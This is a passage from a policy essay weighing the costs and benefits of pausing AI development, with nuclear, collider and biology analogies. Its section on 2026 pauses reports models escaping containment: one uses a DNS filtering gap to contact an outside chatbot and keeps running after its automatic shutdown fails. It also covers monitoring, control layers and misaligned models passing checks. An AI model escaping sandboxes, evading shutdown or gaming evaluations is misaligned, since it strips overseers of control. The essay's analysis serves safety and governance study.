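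Caring more about future generations lowers these limits if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future almost as much weight as the present raises the acceptable risk to about 91%, even when relative risk aversion is 3. Jones explains that there is far more to gain because every future generation would enjoy the longer lives.

This result is no reason to hurry, because it compares launching with never launching. Future generations would get almost all of the same benefit from a launch 30 years later, at a much lower risk. Jones accepts that delay may be best while research can still reduce the danger. He also accepts that his model, like Bostrom's simplest one, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people.

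### What caution has cost in practice

All these costs of delay come from models, but researchers have measured similar costs in other fields, where the people harmed by caution are often hard to identify. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear power stations and burned more imported fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose, people used less power, and more of them died in very cold weather. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. The data cover 21 large cities with 28% of the population, so the national total was probably higher. An earlier estimate put deaths from the evacuation around the plant at 1,232.

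The study shows that the shutdown killed people, on a scale similar to the disaster that prompted it. It does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake. That depends on how the deaths it caused compare with the deaths from any further accidents it prevented, and so on how likely another accident was. The deaths from the first accident don't count in this comparison because the shutdown came too late to prevent them.

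The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Japan switched off power stations that people depended on every day. Most proposals for an AI pause would leave existing models running, so people would keep the services they already had but wait longer for new benefits, as patients wait for a new drug.

Drug regulators must weigh that wait against the risk of approving a drug that doesn't work. The usual standard in the United States allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used data on the harm different diseases do to estimate which standard would harm patients least overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, they found that the best standard would allow a useless drug a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of passing. For prostate cancer, which is much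 less deadly, it would allow only 1.2% to 1.5%.

The usual standard is therefore far too strict for one disease and slightly too lax for the other. Likewise, under the timing rules, a higher death rate during the wait justifies a greater risk to end it.

For someone who counts only existing people, such evidence carries over to AI fairly well. It shows that deaths from delay are real even when nobody can name the victims, and that applying the same level of caution to every case leads to more deaths. But the drug analysis could use data on thousands of patients and many earlier drugs, while nobody has data on launches of superintelligence. Regulators can also limit the harm from their mistakes by withdrawing a bad drug or reconsidering a good one they rejected.

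This evidence matters much less to someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival. Neither the cold winters in Japan nor the slow approval of cancer drugs made extinction more likely, so under the survival-only rule none of those deaths would count against waiting. To show that delay was harmful under that rule, one would need evidence that it exposed humanity to a war, engineered disease or other disaster that could cause extinction.

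## How much safer waiting makes the project

Waiting makes sense only if study makes the project safer faster than the delay does harm. Suppose the launch risk is 20%. Under Bostrom's rule for existing people, at the actual death rate, waiting is justified only if research cuts that risk by at least about half a percentage point a year. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival and expects a background risk of 0.1% a year, a cut of 0.08 percentage points a year is enough. Research that removed a tenth of the risk each year would cut it by two points in the first year, easily meeting either requirement. But nobody knows whether AI research removes a tenth of the risk each year, half of it or hardly any.

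Physicists have more experience of checking in advance whether a project could end in catastrophe.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might start nuclear reactions in the air or the sea. Hackaday's *Why nuclear bombs can't set the world on fire* (2023) explains that he feared hydrogen nuclei would fuse and release more heat until the reaction consumed the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research in Chicago, took the idea very seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

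In the Los Alamos report LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained why a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. They were most concerned about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air and releases energy when its nuclei collide violently enough. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated patch of air produces more energy than it loses. Most of the lost energy is radiation from hot electrons. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of keeping the fire going.

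The three physicists compared energy gains and losses over a wide range of temperatures and exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that all the energy from a reaction stayed where it was released. They also assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted with each other about 16 times as readily as neutrons did with nitrogen in the best available measurements. Even so, the losses were always larger than the gains. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at about 100 billion degrees the losses were only 1.6 times the gains.

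No planned bomb could come close to heating enough air to that temperature. The physicists considered a ball of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it would take the energy from well over 1,000 tonnes of bomb material, even if every atom split and all the energy went into the air. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a much larger fireball, escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off enough extra energy to put the fire out. The physicists still ended their report by calling for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

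LA-602 dates from August 1946, 13 months after the Trinity test of July 1945. Hackaday's article puts it about six months before the test, a common mistake. The physicists had considered the question before LA-602. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski's work had settled it, according to a transcript quoted by undefined314, a user of an online physics forum. But the detailed argument that outsiders can now check was written after the test.

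In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported a more alarming account from Compton. He reportedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. There are good reasons to doubt this account, since LA-602 contains no probability, only a comparison of energy gains and losses, and Bethe remembered the result as showing that ignition was impossible rather than unlikely. The number has also spread by hearsay. Clark (2001) mentioned it in a mailing list message, *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref*, but could not remember where he had heard it.

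If Compton did set such a limit, it was very strict by the standards of the AI debate. A 10% chance of extinction is about 33,000 times that limit.

The calculation showed whether a particular danger existed, but it did not make the bomb any safer. The physicists could do it while the rest of the project continued, so it caused no delay. With AI, researchers also have to change the system they are studying. They would do some of that work even without a pause, so only the extra progress a pause allows should count as its benefit.

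### When the safety argument may be wrong

Particle colliders raised similar fears half a century later. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York in 2000 and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008. Critics worried that collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or "strange matter" that turned everything it touched into more of itself. A third worry was that space might not be in its most stable state, and that a collision might tip it into a more stable one where life could not exist.

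Physicists answered mainly by pointing to cosmic rays, which have collided with the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any machine can reach. If such collisions were dangerous, those bodies should no longer exist. One analysis for the RHIC used this argument to put the chance of a strange-matter disaster below one in 500 million per year.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. The actual chance also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

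P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, so the actual risk is about 1,000 times higher than the report's figure. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change this, and the only way to bring the risk down is to make the argument more reliable.

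A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The strange-matter analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

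In 2005, when the RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the cosmic-ray argument did not account for the problem of lucky survivors, which also affects estimates of natural extinction risk. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. The argument's reassuring conclusion held up, so a flaw in a safety argument does not have to mean that the danger is real.

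The same kind of error caused harm in Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the general theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, part of the bomb's fuel, and those reactions supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were leading experts who knew the stakes, and they worked at the laboratory that had produced LA-602.

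The best protection is to have several arguments that would not all fail for the same reason. In the main safety study for the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three about tiny black holes. Several theories predict that the black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have created similar ones that became trapped inside the Earth and other bodies. And if they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

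Mangano and Giddings published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano said at a conference that the chance of disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The formula shows that such a number means little. If there were a one in a million chance that all three arguments failed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if they did, the risk would be one in a trillion, which is tiny but still 10²⁸ times Mangano's figure.

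Some critics think this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to end the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal. A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the safety argument is wrong. If the argument for the LHC has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, that likelihood would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume the likelihood is that low without a further argument, but they offered no better estimate.

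For AI, people usually start from a much higher number, such as 10%, so adding one in 100,000 makes little difference to their estimates of today's risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the experts' estimates for AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either. Decision-makers often have to act on rough and disputed judgements.

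The correction matters more at the end of a pause, when a developer says the system is safe. Suppose the developer calculates a launch risk of one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the safety argument is flawed and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is. The actual risk is then 1%. Another year of refining the same argument would barely lower that risk, but a second, independent argument of the same quality would cut it to about 0.05%.

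### A year or two, or many years

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, while Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want many years. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland's group does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI systems do much of the research.

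The length of a slowdown also depends on who supports it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by the political will they require. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and would give researchers about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on safety, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support.

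What those periods would achieve depends on the pace of research. The table starts from a launch risk of 20% and assumes that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Launch risk after 6 months | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 16.2% | 7% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 9.8% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 14.1% | 5% | 0.02% |
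| 90% | 6.3% | 0.2% | Practically none |

If research removed 50% of the remaining risk each year, two years would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. That is a great reduction, but a 5% chance of catastrophe is not very small. To reach 1% in two years, research would have to remove about 78% of the remaining risk each year. At 30% a year, reaching 1% would take more than eight years. The plans also differ in how many people work on safety and how much computing power they have, so ten years under Plan A might reduce the risk more than the table shows.

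Amodei and Lifland could both be right if safety progress starts fast and then slows, as Bostrom expects once the dangerous system exists. At the rates invented earlier to illustrate this pattern, the risk falls from 20% to 5.6% in 15 months but takes about 65 years to reach 1%. A short pause would then be well worth it, but would still leave a risk that Lifland considers far too high.

Neither has published a rate that others could check. Amodei can see Anthropic's unreleased research, but he also runs a company that a ten-year slowdown would hurt more than a one-year slowdown. Lifland's group has no models to sell, and it bases its view on its members' judgement of how hard the problem is.

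A company's delay can also add much less time than it seems to, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much later dangerous systems would arrive under Anthropic's measures and Amodei's proposal. The last column adds a simple calculation, assuming that safety research removes half of the remaining risk each year:

| Measure | Typical delay to dangerous systems | Share of the risk removed in that time |
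|---|---|---|
| Starting pretraining six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | About 0.5% |
| A 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 4 weeks | About 5% |
| A 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | 3½ to 5 months | 18% to 25% |

In the waiting-period rows, a dangerous system means AI that can do nearly all office work. The model predicts shorter delays, about two weeks and two months, before AI can fully automate AI research. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low, and all the estimates are very uncertain.

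Moving people to safety work during a pause could achieve more than the delay itself. A company that doubled its safety staff for six weeks would gain up to six extra weeks' worth of safety research, measured at its old pace, even if the dangerous system arrived only three days later. To judge a pause, outsiders therefore need to know what the staff did during it.

### What the pauses of 2026 were used for

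OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026, and its announcements describe what it did with the time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a model built for very long tasks that employees had been trying out. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI withdrew access. It then turned the failures into new tests and improved its safeguards. When it replayed the earlier work, the improved safeguards caught more of the bad actions.

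After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. The monitoring had covered only the work OpenAI considered riskiest, but now had to cover all reinforcement learning and tests in which the more capable models used tools. OpenAI estimated that this took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used, and said that the wider security work had caused great expense and delay.

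The pause from 20 September to 1 October followed another escape. A model that was supposed to be working offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person responded three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

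OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It planned to resume once it had checked its repairs and attacked its own defences again. It also decided to abandon the model that had escaped and start a new training run with better alignment methods.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current safeguards. According to the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), staff spent the September pause finding the cause of the escape and adding blocks in two independent layers. The company now trains its most capable models without internet access, and a central control system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Shutdown no longer depends on each researcher building an off switch into their own program.

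OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new defences. According to its paper *Securing our frontier model training environment*, these attacks found, among other things, escapes from protected virtual machines, new routes to the internet and messages between supposedly isolated tasks. Finding such gaps in a planned test is much better than finding them in a real escape, but finding them so soon after two rounds of repairs suggests that others may remain.

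These pauses led to improvements. In July, the agents exchanged messages for days, and OpenAI began to treat their activity as a security incident only after they had overloaded an internal service. In September, its monitoring detected the escape within minutes. The two independent layers follow the same logic as the separate safety arguments for the LHC, but a clever model might look for one trick that defeats both layers, a risk that the LHC arguments did not face.

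Most of the work went into containing and monitoring the models, and much less into alignment, which means making them inclined to behave well. This was sensible, because OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Because of this focus, the pauses are good evidence that companies can repair known security faults in days or weeks, but weak evidence about how fast they could solve alignment.

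Study can also reveal that a system is more dangerous than people thought. In August, OpenAI suspected that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September, after more tests, so the company needed stronger safeguards to release the model. Later that month, tests also led the company to delay a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

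In August, Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused some training too. An outsider who relied on Anthropic's reassurance in August would have ignored the chance that the argument behind it was wrong, which is the mistake Ord and colleagues warn about.

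Anthropic's later six-week delay to pretraining extends into January, so it is too early to measure the results. Success will be easier to judge if the company spends most of the time protecting its model weights than if it spends most of it on alignment.

### Why nobody can measure safety progress yet

Engineers can measure how fast AI is becoming more capable by giving each new model the same exams, but they have no similar test for the risk of launching a superintelligence. They also have no natural experiment to learn from. Physicists assessing the risk from particle colliders could at least point to cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions for billions of years.

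Researchers can count failures in today's models, but the count may fall because the models behave better, because they have learned to recognise the tests, or because developers have trained them to pass those particular tests. A low count may also be a poor guide to how more capable models will behave.

One approach, which Anthropic has described on its alignment research blog, is to keep checking and retraining a model until it appears well aligned "as best we can tell". Researchers would examine the model by many methods and, if they found signs of misalignment, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. If the model kept failing in the same ways, they would change their plans.

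Under this plan, the chance that a model that passes the checks is misaligned depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose the checks catch nine out of ten misaligned models and never reject a good one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If nine out of ten attempts do, about 47% are. Trying again does not improve these odds unless the training itself gets better. A long series of failures before a pass suggests that most attempts go wrong, which makes the model that passes more likely to be misaligned.

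Other industries require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes something similar before any major reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls this an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI calls for compatible international ways to measure capabilities and decide when development should slow or stop. An agreed measure of safety would help with that decision, but companies have reasons to prefer measures on which they do well.

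The most convincing evidence of progress would be successful predictions. Before training a more capable model, researchers could publish how often they expect it to break rules, cheat or hide what it is doing, and on which kinds of task. Outsiders could then test the finished model on tasks its developers had never seen. If the predictions held for several generations of models, and failures became rarer as the models became more capable, there would be good reason to think the researchers understood what they were building. For other risks, Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check of whether a theory correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents.

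Such tests can rule out frequent failures much more easily than rare ones. If a model completes 3,000 independent tasks without breaking a rule, it probably breaks rules in fewer than one in 1,000 such tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tasks without a violation, and even those would provide little evidence about situations the tasks did not cover.

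Researchers can also measure the quality of the tests. One team could train a fault into a model, such as a hidden aim, and a second team could try to find it without knowing what it was or whether it was there. In the earlier example with a possible loss of 100, a test was useful only if it caught more than 91% of dangerous projects. To show that it met that standard with the usual 95% confidence, the second team would have to find 32 planted faults in a row. If it had found only half of the faults before a year's pause but could find 32 in a row afterward, testing would have clearly improved over the year. The result would still depend on the planted faults being as hard to find as those that arise on their own.

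If instead each more capable model kept escaping or cheating in ways nobody had predicted, no matter how many old faults the developers had repaired, their research would not be keeping up. OpenAI's July and September escapes used different routes, which fits this pattern, but the alarm came much faster in September, which does not. Two incidents are too few to show which way the trend is going.

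## Whether a delay lasts as intended, and ends

The safety gained from a pause depends on how long it actually lasts. A pause may achieve little because the work continues in another form, or it may last decades longer than needed. Biologists have paused dangerous research several times since the 1970s, and their experience is some of the best evidence on both problems.

### The recombinant DNA pause

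In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. No law backed the request, but no one is known to have ignored it.

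The stop lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the likely danger, and that a few should still wait. One new precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began requiring the researchers it funded to follow detailed guidelines.

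Biologists learned little about the hazards during those seven months. The reassuring evidence came later, from experiments done under the guidelines. In one, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. The pause was useful because it gave scientists time to agree on precautions, which let them find out safely that most of the work was harmless.

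In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, also banned the riskier experiments for three months. It extended the ban to about seven months, then let the work go ahead after a panel of residents recommended allowing it with extra safeguards.

Compliance weakened once researchers were competing for a result. In early 1977, a San Francisco team trying to be the first to copy the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the episode only months later.

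### Pauses on making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year because governments and scientists needed more than 60 days to discuss the risks and write rules.

A broader pause followed in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. The White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. In 2016 the NIH accepted that some experiments on bat coronaviruses, partly carried out in Wuhan, fell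 outside the pause, and critics still dispute that decision.

Officials spent the three years on a study of risks and benefits and on a new review process. The study ran to more than 1,000 pages, but it could not establish how likely an accident was, because nobody had good data on how often people make mistakes in laboratories. The pause ended in December 2017, when the review process was ready, although nobody had shown that the experiments were safe.

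In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind, to last until officials had written a stricter policy. They had 120 days to write it but missed the September deadline, so a suspension that might have lasted four months no longer had a clear end date.

### Fewer laboratories, less money

The pauses in biology were much easier to arrange than a pause in AI would be. In 1974 only a small community of scientists could do the experiments, and most of them depended on public grants. Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976. In 2014 the US government could stop 21 projects by withholding money.

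Even fewer organisations can train the most capable AI models, which should make an agreement easier to negotiate. But each has far more to lose. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Their money comes from customers and investors, so a government could not stop them by cutting off grants and would need a law.

A biologist could have secretly broken the 1974 pause in an ordinary laboratory, but would have gained little without publishing the results. An AI company that secretly broke a pause could profit from its discoveries without publishing them. It would need a data centre, which is hard to hide because it may use as much electricity as a city. But outsiders cannot see whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

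### How six weeks becomes three days

An AI company can also fully obey a pause and lose very little time. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining sets the company back two or three days, because its other research continues during the delay, so the training run uses better methods.

This estimate covers only the late start. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the delay pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could slow its progress more than the six-week delay does.

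Waiting periods shrink for a similar reason. Researchers can go on using the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them:

real delay from one wait = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new model)

| How much the new model speeds up research | Real delay from a 60-day wait |
|---|---|
| 10% faster | 5 days |
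| 50% faster | 20 days |
| Twice as fast | 30 days |
| Ten times as fast | 54 days |

If six generations of models lie between today's AI and superintelligence, as Häggström supposes, and each speeds up research by half, six waits of 60 days cause a total delay of about 120 days rather than 360. Gould and Bostock get a similar answer from the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model of AI progress, in which a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

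Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would cause 3½ to 5 months of delay, on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Without the second assumption, a company could avoid the delay entirely by splitting a gain into steps too small for the rule to apply. If the rule covers every step, splitting a 50% gain into two equal steps doesn't help the company, because it loses 11 days at each step, or 22 in all.

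The estimates also depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is hard to measure. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. This implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, even if the company were banned from using any AI for research, it would lose only about 25 days of progress out of every 60.

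Small changes to a model's assumptions can move its predicted dates by more than any of these delays. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a variant of the AI Futures model in which AI is slow to learn which experimental results will matter in real use. The variant predicts that AI will first outperform top experts in February 2029, compared with June 2027 under the original assumption. If AI does speed up research more slowly, each waiting period will also cause a shorter delay, though researchers will have more time overall.

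Better measurements could settle much of this. A company could give matched teams the same research problems, let one use the new model and the other the old, and publish the difference in speed. Anyone could then put the result into the formula.

Cutting the computing power available for research causes a longer delay, because it slows the work whichever model the researchers use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use at most 15% of their computing power for research on capabilities, compared with 64% for an unrestricted company in their example. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to arrange something that lasts longer.

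*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, says it would be ideal to combine the two measures, because a compute cap slows research at once and a deployment lag has more lasting benefits.

### What builds up during a pause

A pause can last its full length and still be followed by a dangerous jump in progress, because computing power and methods can build up during the pause and be put to use suddenly when it ends. This buildup is called an overhang.

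Suppose a government bans large training runs for two years. Factories keep making chips, and the computing power available to a developer doubles each year. Researchers keep finding better methods, which cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, the recent rate. When the ban ends, the developer has four times as much computing power and needs only a ninth as much for the same result. Its first new model can therefore be as capable as one trained by the old methods with 36 times as much computation as its last model used.

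Without the ban, the developer might have made the same advance in four steps, each about 2.4 times as large as the one before, and found new problems at every step. Bostrom adds that, because of the ban, the world would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI first.

The size of the jump depends on what the ban covers:

| What continues during the two years | Size of the jump when the ban ends |
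|---|---|
| More chips and better methods | 36 times |
| Better methods only | 9 times |
| More chips only | 4 times |
| Neither | No jump |

A 36-fold jump is probably too high an estimate for a real ban. Researchers test new methods by training models, so they would find fewer methods without large training runs, and companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training. But some of the overhang would remain. This is one reason annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would stop companies from using a new model but let them keep training the next one.

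Limits on chips and research would shrink the overhang, but each would address only part of it. A cap like Larsen and Dean's slows the search for better methods, but a company keeps its chips and could return them to research as soon as the cap ends. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research and move large clusters of chips into monitored facilities, but the existing chips would remain.

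Governments could also end a pause gradually. If they allowed one new training run every six months, each only 2.4 times as large as the last, measured by what it can achieve, developers would take two years to use up the overhang. Researchers could then study the same steps they would have seen without the pause. But the rules would have to stay in force for two more years, when companies would most want them lifted.

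Anthropic's next model will be a small test of whether a delay lasts. If it arrives six weeks late but is as capable as people would have expected by that later date, the delay will mostly have built up an overhang. If it is only as capable as the model that would have come out six weeks earlier, the delay will have slowed progress.

### Checking that nobody cheats

Nearly every limit on AI research requires someone to check how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that a company can get around almost any restriction, even a rule about which models its staff may use, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

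The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to record every job that runs on their chips and sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Each company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the figures.

Dean and Larsen (2026) admit, in a fuller version of their proposal, that these basic checks would not be enough during a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21% for capabilities research, which is 40% more than the cap allows but about a third of the 64% in their example. Executives might also lie, or staff might label capabilities research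 as safety research without quite meaning to deceive.

Simpler rules are easier to check. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that a government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Any research would then break the rule. A looser version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. Because rivals could read it, companies would be unlikely to hide their best ideas about capabilities there, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety.

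Checking on other countries is harder. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989.

A treaty on AI would need inspectors, but they would not have to be perfect. If they had a 30% chance each year of finding a hidden project, a ten-year project would have only a 3% chance of finishing undetected, while a three-year project would have a 34% chance. An overhang makes cheating more tempting, because a secret project can start with better chips and methods and finish sooner.

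Governments could test the inspectors by having one team hide a large computing cluster and another try to find it. They could test company auditors the same way, by asking a few employees to disguise some capabilities research as something else.

### Whether a ban needs a surveillance state

According to Constantin, Max Hodak objected that enforcing a training ban would require a surveillance state. Whether he is right depends mostly on how long the ban lasts.

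At first, governments would need to watch only a small number of data centres. A single H100 chip would need about 32 years to perform the 10²⁴ operations that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets as its main limit, so nobody could secretly train a forbidden model at home.

That would change if methods kept improving. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds a year, one such chip could produce an equally capable model in a year after a little over three years of improvement. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to one-third a year, reaching that point would take about eight and a half years. Newer chips would shorten both periods. Bostrom describes the extreme case, a pause that holds until people can build dangerous AI on consumer hardware, by which point nobody can control it any more.

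Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a pause of a year or two and much stronger against a ban that lasts for decades. Enforcing a long ban would require either watching what researchers study and publish, to stop them from finding better methods, or monitoring a very large number of ordinary computers. The best evidence would be how fast methods improve while restrictions are in force. If they kept improving at close to today's rate, a long ban could last only by becoming steadily more intrusive.

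### Other ways a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Besides overhang, cheating, a repressive system of enforcement and a pause that comes too early, he worries about side effects on politics and the economy. He does not estimate how likely any of them is, but researchers could look for signs of each:

| How a pause could backfire | Evidence that it was happening |
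|---|---|
| Companies fill in forms instead of reducing the real risks | Independent testers find as many dangerous faults as before the rules |
| An exemption for national security moves AI work into the military | Classified projects employ a growing share of researchers and chips |
| Work moves to less careful companies or countries | Researchers and new data centres move outside the area the pause covers |
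| Talk of a pause convinces governments that AI is worth racing for | Governments increase spending on AI and cite the campaign as a reason |
| The economy shrinks, and people fight over what is left | Growth falls more than in similar countries with no pause |
| Existing dangers last longer because better AI is not there to help | Newer models stop attacks that older models miss |
| Some campaigners turn to violence | Threats and attacks against AI staff increase |
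| AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside | Companies cut their safety teams after campaigns for a pause |

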